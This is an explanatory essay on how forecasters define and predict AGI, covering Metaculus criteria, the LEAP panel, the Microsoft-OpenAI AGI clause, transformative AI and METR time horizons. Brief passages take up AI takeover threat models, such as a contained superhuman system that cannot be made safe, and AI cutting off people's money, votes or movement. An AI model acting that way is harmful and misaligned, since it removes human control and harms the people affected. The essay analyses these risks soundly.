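A checklist produces useful forecasts only if people predict when a system will pass the tests on it. Metaculus users see the headline first, and "the first general AI system" suggests much more than a system that can pass two benchmarks, hold a conversation and assemble a model car, so they may forecast the headline instead.

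A system could settle the question about general AI while the one about weakly general AI remains open, although readers would expect the opposite order from the headlines. This is possible because the general question includes no Atari game and no limit on SAT exams.

There is some evidence that forecasters do read the criteria. In the fall of 2025 they gave a 96% chance of human-machine parity before 2040. At about the same time, forecasters on Anthony's other question page gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045. The difference is reasonable given the criteria, because the parity exam does not require a robot. It is hard to understand from the headlines alone, since a machine with intelligence on a par with humans would presumably count as general AI. The two questions had somewhat different forecasters, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

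Other evidence suggests that many people are forecasting AI progress in general rather than the specific tests. Metaculus lists factors that its users think would change the date. On the general question in November 2026, the top twelve included a war over Taiwan, government regulation, a collapse in funding and a solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values. None of them concerned model cars or Turing test judges. A war could also delay a car-building robot, but one would expect people forecasting four specific tests to mention at least one of those tests.

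Others also leave out or misstate the criteria when they repeat the forecasts. Blockchain News described the SAT item as requiring roughly 75% accuracy, but the question requires a score at the 75th percentile of students. Readers need to know the four tests before they can compare a Metaculus date for AGI with any other forecast.

### A question that Metaculus annulled

Some checklist questions never produce a score. Metaculus' question about when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts attracted 185 forecasters and was open in November 2025. Metaculus later annulled it, so nobody will gain or lose points on it. The site has given no public explanation that settles why it annulled the question.

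Forecasting itself may have been part of the difficulty. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting ability has no absolute scale. Being right 85% of the time is excellent on hard questions and poor on whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters who answered the same questions. Whether a machine is "better than humans" then depends on which humans and which questions, and on whether it must beat individuals or their combined forecast.

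The date when AI matches humans depends on which humans it is compared with, as results from 2026 show. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that as of May the professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat every individual AI system there. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat the top humans on traditional questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's tournaments. An average user would have lost to AI systems earlier than the professionals did.

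The last median forecast on the annulled question was August 2032, which now looks several years too late. The error would have been on record if the question had been resolved.

Metaculus has another question on whether an AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. In June 2026 its users put the chance at 98%. A tournament has named competitors, a common set of questions and final scores, so the result should be much less open to dispute.

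## The view that judges should decide

A tournament can settle whether machines forecast better than people, but no such contest exists for nursing, diplomacy or most other work. People who favor using judges accept that no list of tests will cover everything "human-level" means, so they would let informed people decide once the machines exist.

Anyone who writes a test today has to guess what will be difficult for the systems of 2050, and past guesses have turned out poorly. The Metaculus question about weakly general AI dates from 2020 and is already held up by a video game requirement and a rule about training data. A judge could overlook a failure like that, and could also count a serious weakness against a machine even if nobody in 2026 had thought to test for it. Courts use similar judgment to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, since no legislature could list every careless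 act in advance.

Using a panel's verdict also replaces a vague term with an event that forecasters can score. Deciding whether AGI exists takes judgment, but a clairvoyant could count how many panel members say it does without using any.

The drawback is that judges can change the standard, as people did after computers mastered chess. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the author suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. If so, whether a panel judges a system to be human-level depends partly on when the panel meets.

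### A majority of the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). LEAP also surveys the general public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions.

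The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

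- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The professional's performance is that of 2025.

- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The panelists would have a definition to apply, and it settles several things that the HLMI definition leaves open, such as which human the machine must beat. Fixing the standard at 2025 also keeps it from rising as professionals get better with AI's help. But nobody is likely to run the comparison for every desk occupation, and a panel in 2050 would need to know how good a 90th-percentile tax accountant was in 2025, so the panelists would probably vote on a general impression.

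It is also not quite clear which definition the judges would apply. A footnote to the same post describes the event as the first year in which a product on the market does better than the best humans at "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Compared with the definition in the main text, this raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best, drops the limit on cost, and no longer requires success in every occupation. An AI that beat 95% of lawyers but not the best ones could meet the main definition and fail the footnote's, while one that beat everyone at most desk tasks but was poor at, say, social work could do the reverse. The main definition is much more detailed and is presumably the one to use, but a forecaster who had the footnote in mind was predicting a different event.

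### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. The experts also estimated when the panel would agree, assuming that it does, and the median year was 2050. Probabilities based on these estimates have to be multiplied by 0.8 to account for that assumption, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40% rather than 50%.

| By the end of | Chance if the panel ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
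|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 assuming a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

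The result is odd next to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as people. LEAP's AGI should therefore come no later than HLMI, but it is forecast ten years later, in a survey taken after two and a half more years of rapid progress. A panel might take a while to agree that AGI has arrived, but hardly a decade. More likely, the two surveys' respondents differ, or LEAP's longer definition makes respondents think harder about what could go wrong.

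### Whether Nick Bostrom says so

An earlier project of the Forecasting Research Institute left the verdict to one man. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. One question, "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI", concerned the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

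| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A single judge cannot deadlock, and Bostrom has thought about the subject for longer than most. But the result then depends on how one person uses a word. At least one team of forecasters treated convincing him as a separate obstacle from creating AGI, and wrote that unknown impossibilities might stand in the way of "AGI creation or Nick Bostrom Convincing".

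A survey after the tournament suggests that the choice of judge mattered a good deal. In it, superforecasters estimated the chance of AGI directly, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. Their median estimate was 13% by 2070. Interpolating linearly between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts of whether Bostrom would recognize AGI gives about 42% by 2070. Perhaps superforecasters expected him to recognize AGI well before it could replace every worker. The later survey also offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents, so some of the difference may not be due to the choice of judge.

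### Why Metaculus users expect AGI sooner

In June 2026, weeks after the LEAP survey, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was February 2033, 17 years before LEAP's 2050. But the Metaculus median allows for the chance that general AI comes very late or never. The LEAP year that also allows for this is 2057, so the comparable gap is about 24 years.

Some of this must come from the definitions. LEAP requires success in every desk occupation, a product on sale at a capped price, and a majority vote. Metaculus requires one system to pass four tests. LEAP's standard looks much harder overall, although one of the Metaculus tests is assembling a model car and LEAP doesn't require a robot.

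The XPT gives a rough idea of how much the definition can matter, because it asked the same pool of people about a checklist and the Bostrom question. The checklist resembled the Metaculus ones, with a Turing test, exam questions, programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Superforecasters' median date for the checklist was 2060, while their answers on the Bostrom question reach 50% around 2077. The experts' dates were 2046 and about 2056. Moving from a checklist to a verdict therefore added about 17 years for superforecasters and about 10 for experts.

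The XPT also shows how much forecasts depend on who makes them. Hadshar places the XPT's checklist between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus users expected the harder of their two questions to resolve in 2040. Superforecasters gave 2060 for the XPT checklist, even though it was easier, and experts gave 2046.

Either explanation could account for a large part of the 24 years, but the 2022 figures are too old and come from too few people for a more precise split. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out how much each explanation contributes by giving LEAP panelists the Metaculus criteria, or Metaculus could do so by posting the LEAP question.

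If much of the gap comes from who answered, the recent record favors the Metaculus users, or at least counts against LEAP's later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less.

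In the eighth wave, panelists predicted the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This is a reason to treat 2057 as late rather than early, though underestimating software progress in 2026 doesn't prove that someone is wrong about every desk occupation in 2050. Some experts have since changed their views substantially. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

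### The panel in the Microsoft-OpenAI contract

Judges had a much more consequential job in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, which began in 2019. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when that was. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* describes how this gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI as early as possible, to regain control of its technology, and gave Microsoft a reason to slow the process down.

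An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft on October 28, 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts or give the standard they would apply, and Scientific American asked how they would decide.

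The panel had nothing to verify, because OpenAI had not declared AGI by the time the panel was dropped. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the clause's wording. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On April 27 they replaced the panel, after six months, with two fixed dates. Revenue payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, though no longer exclusively.

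Both companies accepted a date, which neither could dispute, in place of a judgment on which billions of dollars depended. They may have had many commercial reasons for the change, so it isn't enough to conclude that they had given up on expert verdicts in general.

An independent panel is a sensible way to avoid judges with stakes, but it is hard to find independent people among those who know the most. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, remarks that the people setting the standard for AGI are the same people sitting the exam. LEAP's panel includes industry leaders too. Its panelists also have a less obvious stake, because they are forecasting a vote they may later take part in. Someone who predicted 2050 would have a small reason to vote "no" in 2040. With hundreds of voters, that matters much less than it would on a committee of three.

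### Predicting opinions instead of machines

Critics of LEAP object more fundamentally that a forecast of a vote mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the voters. The objection arose over a first-wave question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

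Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so a respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, which doesn't reveal that probability. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

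The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority. But a forecast of the panel's verdict can still differ from a forecast of AI progress, as the blogger titotal shows with numbers in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and would mistakenly announce it 20% of the time if progress were slower. Her forecast of the verdict should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Someone who reads the 36% as her probability of rapid progress will overestimate it by 13 percentage points.

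Ezra Karger of the LEAP team replied that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also trusts the panel more than any one member, who may stubbornly see rapid progress whatever happens. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking forecasters for both their own probability of a scenario and the probability that the panel will choose it. That seems clearly right, and it would add one line to the survey.

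How much the two numbers differ depends on how far informed people agree about the same machines. Volcanologists would agree about an eruption, but responses to LEAP's scenarios suggest less agreement about AI. In the "slow" scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to AGI, if not AGI outright, and very unlikely by 2030. One of the LEAP report's authors answered that some people thought it had already happened in 2025. If people can disagree that much about a page of concrete description, a vote on "AGI" may depend on who is on the panel.

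### Judges who leave

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, but its AGI question runs to 2100. Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100. XPT superforecasters nevertheless put more than half of their probability on those 50 years as the period when he would first affirm that AGI exists. Unless they expected someone to replace him as judge or medicine to greatly extend his life, they were probably forecasting when AGI would arrive and paying little attention to whether Bostrom would be alive to affirm it.

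Rules for succession can solve part of this problem. The Kurzweil-Kapor wager lets each man send a substitute, and a LEAP question could name an institution to recruit a new panel by the same criteria if the old one has disbanded. The new members would still bring their own idea of AGI, and by 2090 they would have lived with capable machines all their lives. A written definition tied to the performance of professionals in 2025 limits how much that idea can change the verdict, if someone keeps a record of what those professionals could do.

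## The view that forecasters should drop the phrase

Some forecasters think "Does human-level AI exist?" is the wrong question, whether the answer depends on superiority at every task, a list of tests or a panel's verdict. People want AI forecasts because they care about jobs, the pace of science or the risk of losing control, and a date for "human-level AI" gives them little idea which of these will have changed by then.

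A system could also change the world without being human-level. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* that he wanted to drop some "unnecessary baggage" from the debate about AGI, because something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history. The idea is older than the current debate. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to replace people in any function of an organization, and discussed this in purely economic terms.

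### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against the term in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They expect that no particular level of ability will stand out when a system reaches it, and that the effects will depend on products, laws and workplaces that take decades to change. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could doubt and which affected the war almost at once. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they argue, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

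Narayanan and Kapoor also find a fault in each kind of definition. Some define AGI by its effects, as OpenAI's charter does with "most economically valuable work". But whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, not just on the software. Others define AGI by how a system works inside, for instance whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. Most use tests, and developers can build systems that beat the tests without being useful. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

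Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed is less secure than their claim about definitions. It rests mainly on how slowly electricity, computers and the internet spread, and AI may spread faster. They also accept that AI which improves itself could have more sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. So they think some abilities are worth watching for, but they don't think the term "AGI" identifies them.

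### Different decisions, different thresholds

Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, argued that the right threshold depends on what the forecast is for. He first wrote a general definition of high-level machine intelligence, then showed how he would change it for two narrower purposes:

| | General definition | Effects on jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US government's list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation |
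| Comparison human | Median worker | Median worker | 90th-percentile worker |
| Training time allowed | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Highest cost | 10,000 times a worker's | The same as a worker's | Any |

The differences make sense. No employer will pay 10,000 times an accountant's salary for a machine that does the same work, so a question about jobs needs a tight limit on cost. A system that can break into computer networks could be dangerous even if only one laboratory can afford to run it, and being unable to do physical work such as cutting hair would not make it less dangerous.

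Either of the narrower events could happen first. Cheap, mediocre machines might take over most occupations before any machine is an excellent negotiator or AI researcher, or a very expensive system might excel at those few jobs while nearly everyone else keeps working as before. Forecasters therefore can't warn people about both events with a single date for "human-level AI".

Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 war games in which players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base safety measures on what AI can do, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people use it. They think policies on labor and education can wait for measurable economic effects.

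This is a good argument for people who know what they have to decide. Others want a forecast for 2050 because they don't yet know which decisions they will face, and a general question still has some use for them. Muehlhauser's approach also leaves the exact thresholds to the person writing the question, who would have trouble defending 70% of occupations over 60%.

### Transformative AI

The best-known substitute is "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The test for its arrival is whether the world has changed that much and whether AI caused the change. AI could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities.

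Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed version. Any one of these would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.

- AI that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly human cost.

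- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology based on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The second comes closest to a question someone could score. It fixes the tasks as of 2016, so the standard doesn't change when people whose work has been automated take up new kinds of work. The other two depend on what people will one day give credit to.

The term "transformative AI" seems to cause as much confusion as the one it was meant to replace. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. They have often heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some writers meant effects like those of electricity or the combustion engine, while others meant something more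 drastic.

People who agree on the size of the change may still measure it differently. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any other. But the world economy grew by a much larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, and computers contributed to that growth. Someone who measures the change by total output could argue that software has already been transformative.

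Forecasts of transformative AI may also be impossible to judge until decades after their deadline. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Muehlhauser explains that the full impact need not have happened by 2036, as long as it is more or less "locked in" by then. Historians might be able to say in 2070 whether it was, but they would have to separate the effects of AI from those of cheap energy, new medicines or a long peace. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to defining AGI by its effects applies fully here.

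Defenders of the phrase can reply that describing the right event roughly is more useful than defining some other event precisely. That is reasonable for a foundation choosing which problems to work on, as Karnofsky was, but a rough description doesn't help anyone score forecasts.

### Automated science, and the point of no return

Karnofsky later proposed PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is closer to something one could observe. It means AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or many working together.

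Karnofsky singles out science because of a feedback loop. The number of minds working on new ideas limits how many there are, and the human population grows slowly. If AI could do the research, it could find cheaper ways to run more AI, which would produce more ideas. He thinks PASTA is more likely than not to arrive this century.

An observer would have to find out whether research still needs people. This is easier than identifying an industrial revolution, but "essentially all" raises the same problem as "every task" does for HLMI. For example, it is unclear whether AI that did everything except repair the laboratory equipment would count. The definition also doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. Research might be automated gradually over thirty years, with no obvious jump in the rate of discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that producing new findings is what holds science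 back.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, proposed planning around a different date, the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer make much difference. He gives examples of how this could happen years before any AI holds political power. A laboratory might have a superhuman system that it keeps contained but can't make safe, while competitors are about to build and release their own. Or AI might be so profitable that political opposition prevents any slowdown.

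This may well be the date that matters most for someone choosing a career, since safety work is too late if it only produces results afterward. But nobody could score a forecast of it, because the date depends on whose influence one means and what they might have tried. Even someone who knew the whole future would have to judge what would have happened if people had acted differently. Kokotajlo notes that influence may fade over several years and may already be fading. Forecasters who take his point seriously still have to choose observable events to predict instead.

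### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that avoids most of these difficulties. Its staff estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of software tasks, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Forecasters can predict time horizons without deciding what "human-level" means, and can check their predictions within months.

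In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) shows how useful that can be. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours. By March 5, she had concluded that her forecast was much too low, and her new guess was over 100 hours. She found her error within two months, which nobody who forecast human-level AI for 2050 has done.

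But models are becoming too capable for these tasks to measure precisely. The 95% confidence interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR has also had to change the measure. In January, METR (2026) released a version with 34% more tasks and re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some of the others were no longer available. In a March post, METR (2026) explained that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

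This makes even Cotra's forecasts hard to score. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that leading models had reached about a work week by November, on a task set with much longer tasks than the original. A work week of forty hours would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess. But she made both forecasts before the task set changed, so it is hard to say how far off either was.

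It is also unclear whether a task's length means anything when the task is long. Cotra compares a large software project to an arithmetic test with 100 questions, which is a set of 100 tasks that take 30 seconds each. If most month-long projects break down into shorter pieces, AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to keep going on a project of any size. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. Sarma and colleagues want governments to rethink their assumptions once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, but the measure may stop working at about that length.

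A long time horizon also doesn't show that AI can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Asking which answers would change someone's mind

Forecasters need a way to choose among the many possible substitutes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much one would learn from the answer to each question.

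The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

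A question scores well if the answer is likely to change the forecaster's view. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't, a change of 5 percentage points either way. A second event has only a 1% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 60% if it happened and lower it to about 9.5% if it didn't, an average change of 1 point. A question about the first event is therefore more informative.

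McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. These are some of the results:

| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut off many people's money, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% |
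| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Kurzweil-Kapor bet on the Turing test (popular question) | 0.27% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity (popular question) | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every popular one. On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones that do. The new questions that resolve later were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

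The exact ratios mean little because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgments. The general result is more believable, because the popular questions were never designed to be informative about extinction. For the same reason, the low scores don't show that the parity exam is useless. Someone planning an education system might learn more from it than from anything else in the table. The top question also has a practical drawback, because its warning would come only after deaths on a large scale.

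The method didn't get rid of the term "AGI" either. One question that experts found particularly informative was whether there will be no AGI aligned with human values by 2070. To make that question resolvable, the researchers had to define AGI, and they used skill at answering hard questions and at programming. This is a short checklist of the kind Metaculus uses.

### Losing the comparison with older forecasts

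Dropping the phrase would also make it harder to compare forecasts over time. Readers can tell how far researchers' forecasts moved from one AI Impacts survey to the next only because AI Impacts kept its definition of HLMI the same. If every group switched to its own preferred substitute, nobody could tell whether forecasts differed because expectations had changed or because the questions had.

Surveys can avoid this by asking the old question alongside the new ones for a few rounds. METR did something similar when it ran 14 of the earlier models on its new tasks, which lets researchers link the two versions. A question writer can also name the version to use.

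These remedies work best over short periods. A question about time horizons in 2027 has a fair chance of resolving before the measure changes again, but software tasks from 2026 are unlikely to challenge the systems of 2050. For dates that distant, Karnofsky's condition about the jobs of 2016 looks more durable, provided someone records what those jobs involved and what they paid.

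## Better than humans at most tasks, worse at some

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had checked the proof with several programs and found every step valid.

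The same month, Google researchers published a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in sets of four close variants. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The best five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

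The test overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an early panel had got it wrong. Human raters tried one question from each set and were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' scores. Nobody tested whether the raters would be right four times in a row.

But models and people do worst on different kinds of questions. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on images (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on images. The two groups' percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. A model can therefore outperform people overall and still make mistakes that few people would make.

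### Four rules for a yes or no

Whether a system with this kind of partial superiority is human-level depends on how the definition combines its results:

- Every task. The system must do at least as well as the comparison human at all of them.

- A share of tasks. The system must do at least as well at some percentage of them, such as 90%.

- A weighted average. Someone scores the system against the human on each task, gives each task a weight, and averages the scores.

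- The weakest ability. The system's overall score is its lowest score on anything the definition treats as essential.

The first and last rules produce the same result if they use the same list and the same passing mark. But people usually apply the last rule to a few broad abilities, such as memory, and it also shows how far the system falls short.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each of which takes a person one hour. A machine does nine of them in 20 minutes each and the tenth in two hours, all as well as the person does, so it finishes the job in five hours and the person in ten. Now suppose a second machine is just as good at the first nine tasks but can't do the tenth at all.

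| | Half as fast at the tenth task | Unable to do the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Fails | Fails |
| 90% of tasks | Passes | Passes |
| Average speed (person = 1) | 2.75, passes | 2.7, passes |
| Weakest task (person = 1) | 0.5, fails | 0, fails |
| Time to finish the job alone | 5 hours | Never |

One machine does the whole job in half the time and the other never finishes it, but none of the four rules distinguishes them. Both machines fail the strict rules and pass the lenient ones.

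The average is misleading here partly because it is an arithmetic mean. The first machine's average speed is 2.75 times the person's, but it does the whole job only twice as fast. The harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the speeds, matches the time for the whole job. Here it is 10 ÷ (9/3 + 1/0.5) = 2. As the speed at the tenth task approaches zero, the harmonic mean does too.

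The comparison also depends on how much of a person's time each kind of task takes. If the tenth kind took 40% of that time instead of 10%, the first machine would take eight hours for it and two for the rest, and would be no faster than the person.

The two machines are equally useful if a person does the tenth task. The job then takes four hours with either machine, and the person works for one hour instead of ten. Under a definition that requires the system to work unaided, the first machine is far more capable than the second, but an employer who is happy to keep one worker in ten would not care which one to buy. Output per worker could rise at most tenfold, because the job would still take an hour even if the machine did the other nine tasks instantly.

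### When every occupation has to qualify

Some definitions relax the standard for tasks but require success in every occupation, as LEAP's does for desk work. This can make them almost as strict as definitions that require success at every task.

Suppose there are 500 occupations on the list, and each independently has a 99% chance of qualifying by 2050. The probability that all 500 qualify is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, although 495 would qualify on average. Muehlhauser's general definition, which requires 95% of occupations, would almost certainly be met. The strict rule, which requires all 500, would have an even chance of being met only if each occupation had a 99.86% chance of qualifying.

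As with the tasks that HLMI requires, it is unrealistic to treat the occupations as independent. Lawyers, nurses and sales managers all need to remember what a client or patient told them last month, so many occupations might qualify or fail together depending on whether AI learned to do that reliably. If all 500 qualified or failed together, the chance that they all qualify would be 99%. So a forecaster who is 99% sure about each occupation could reasonably give almost any probability for all of them. That probability depends mostly on how closely the remaining obstacles are linked, which forecasters rarely discuss.

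Humanity's First Exam has some data on how failures cluster, though for simple questions rather than occupations. Its questions come in sets of four near-copies. Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly in all four tries. If its failures on different questions had been independent, it would have done this for every question in 77.4% of the sets (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%, so failing one question did little to predict failure on its near-copies. However, different models often failed the same question. On one variant of a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes, while the models had little trouble with the other three variants.

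This suggests that models can keep failing at one task after mastering closely related ones. If the same is true of occupations, a few odd cases could keep the strict rule from being met for a long time. But the comparison is loose, because a system can usually do a job despite failing at one small part of it.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It covers non-physical tasks, including the learning of new skills, and judges systems by what they can do rather than how they do it or whether anyone uses them. Above level 0, which means no AI, the scale has five levels:

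| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
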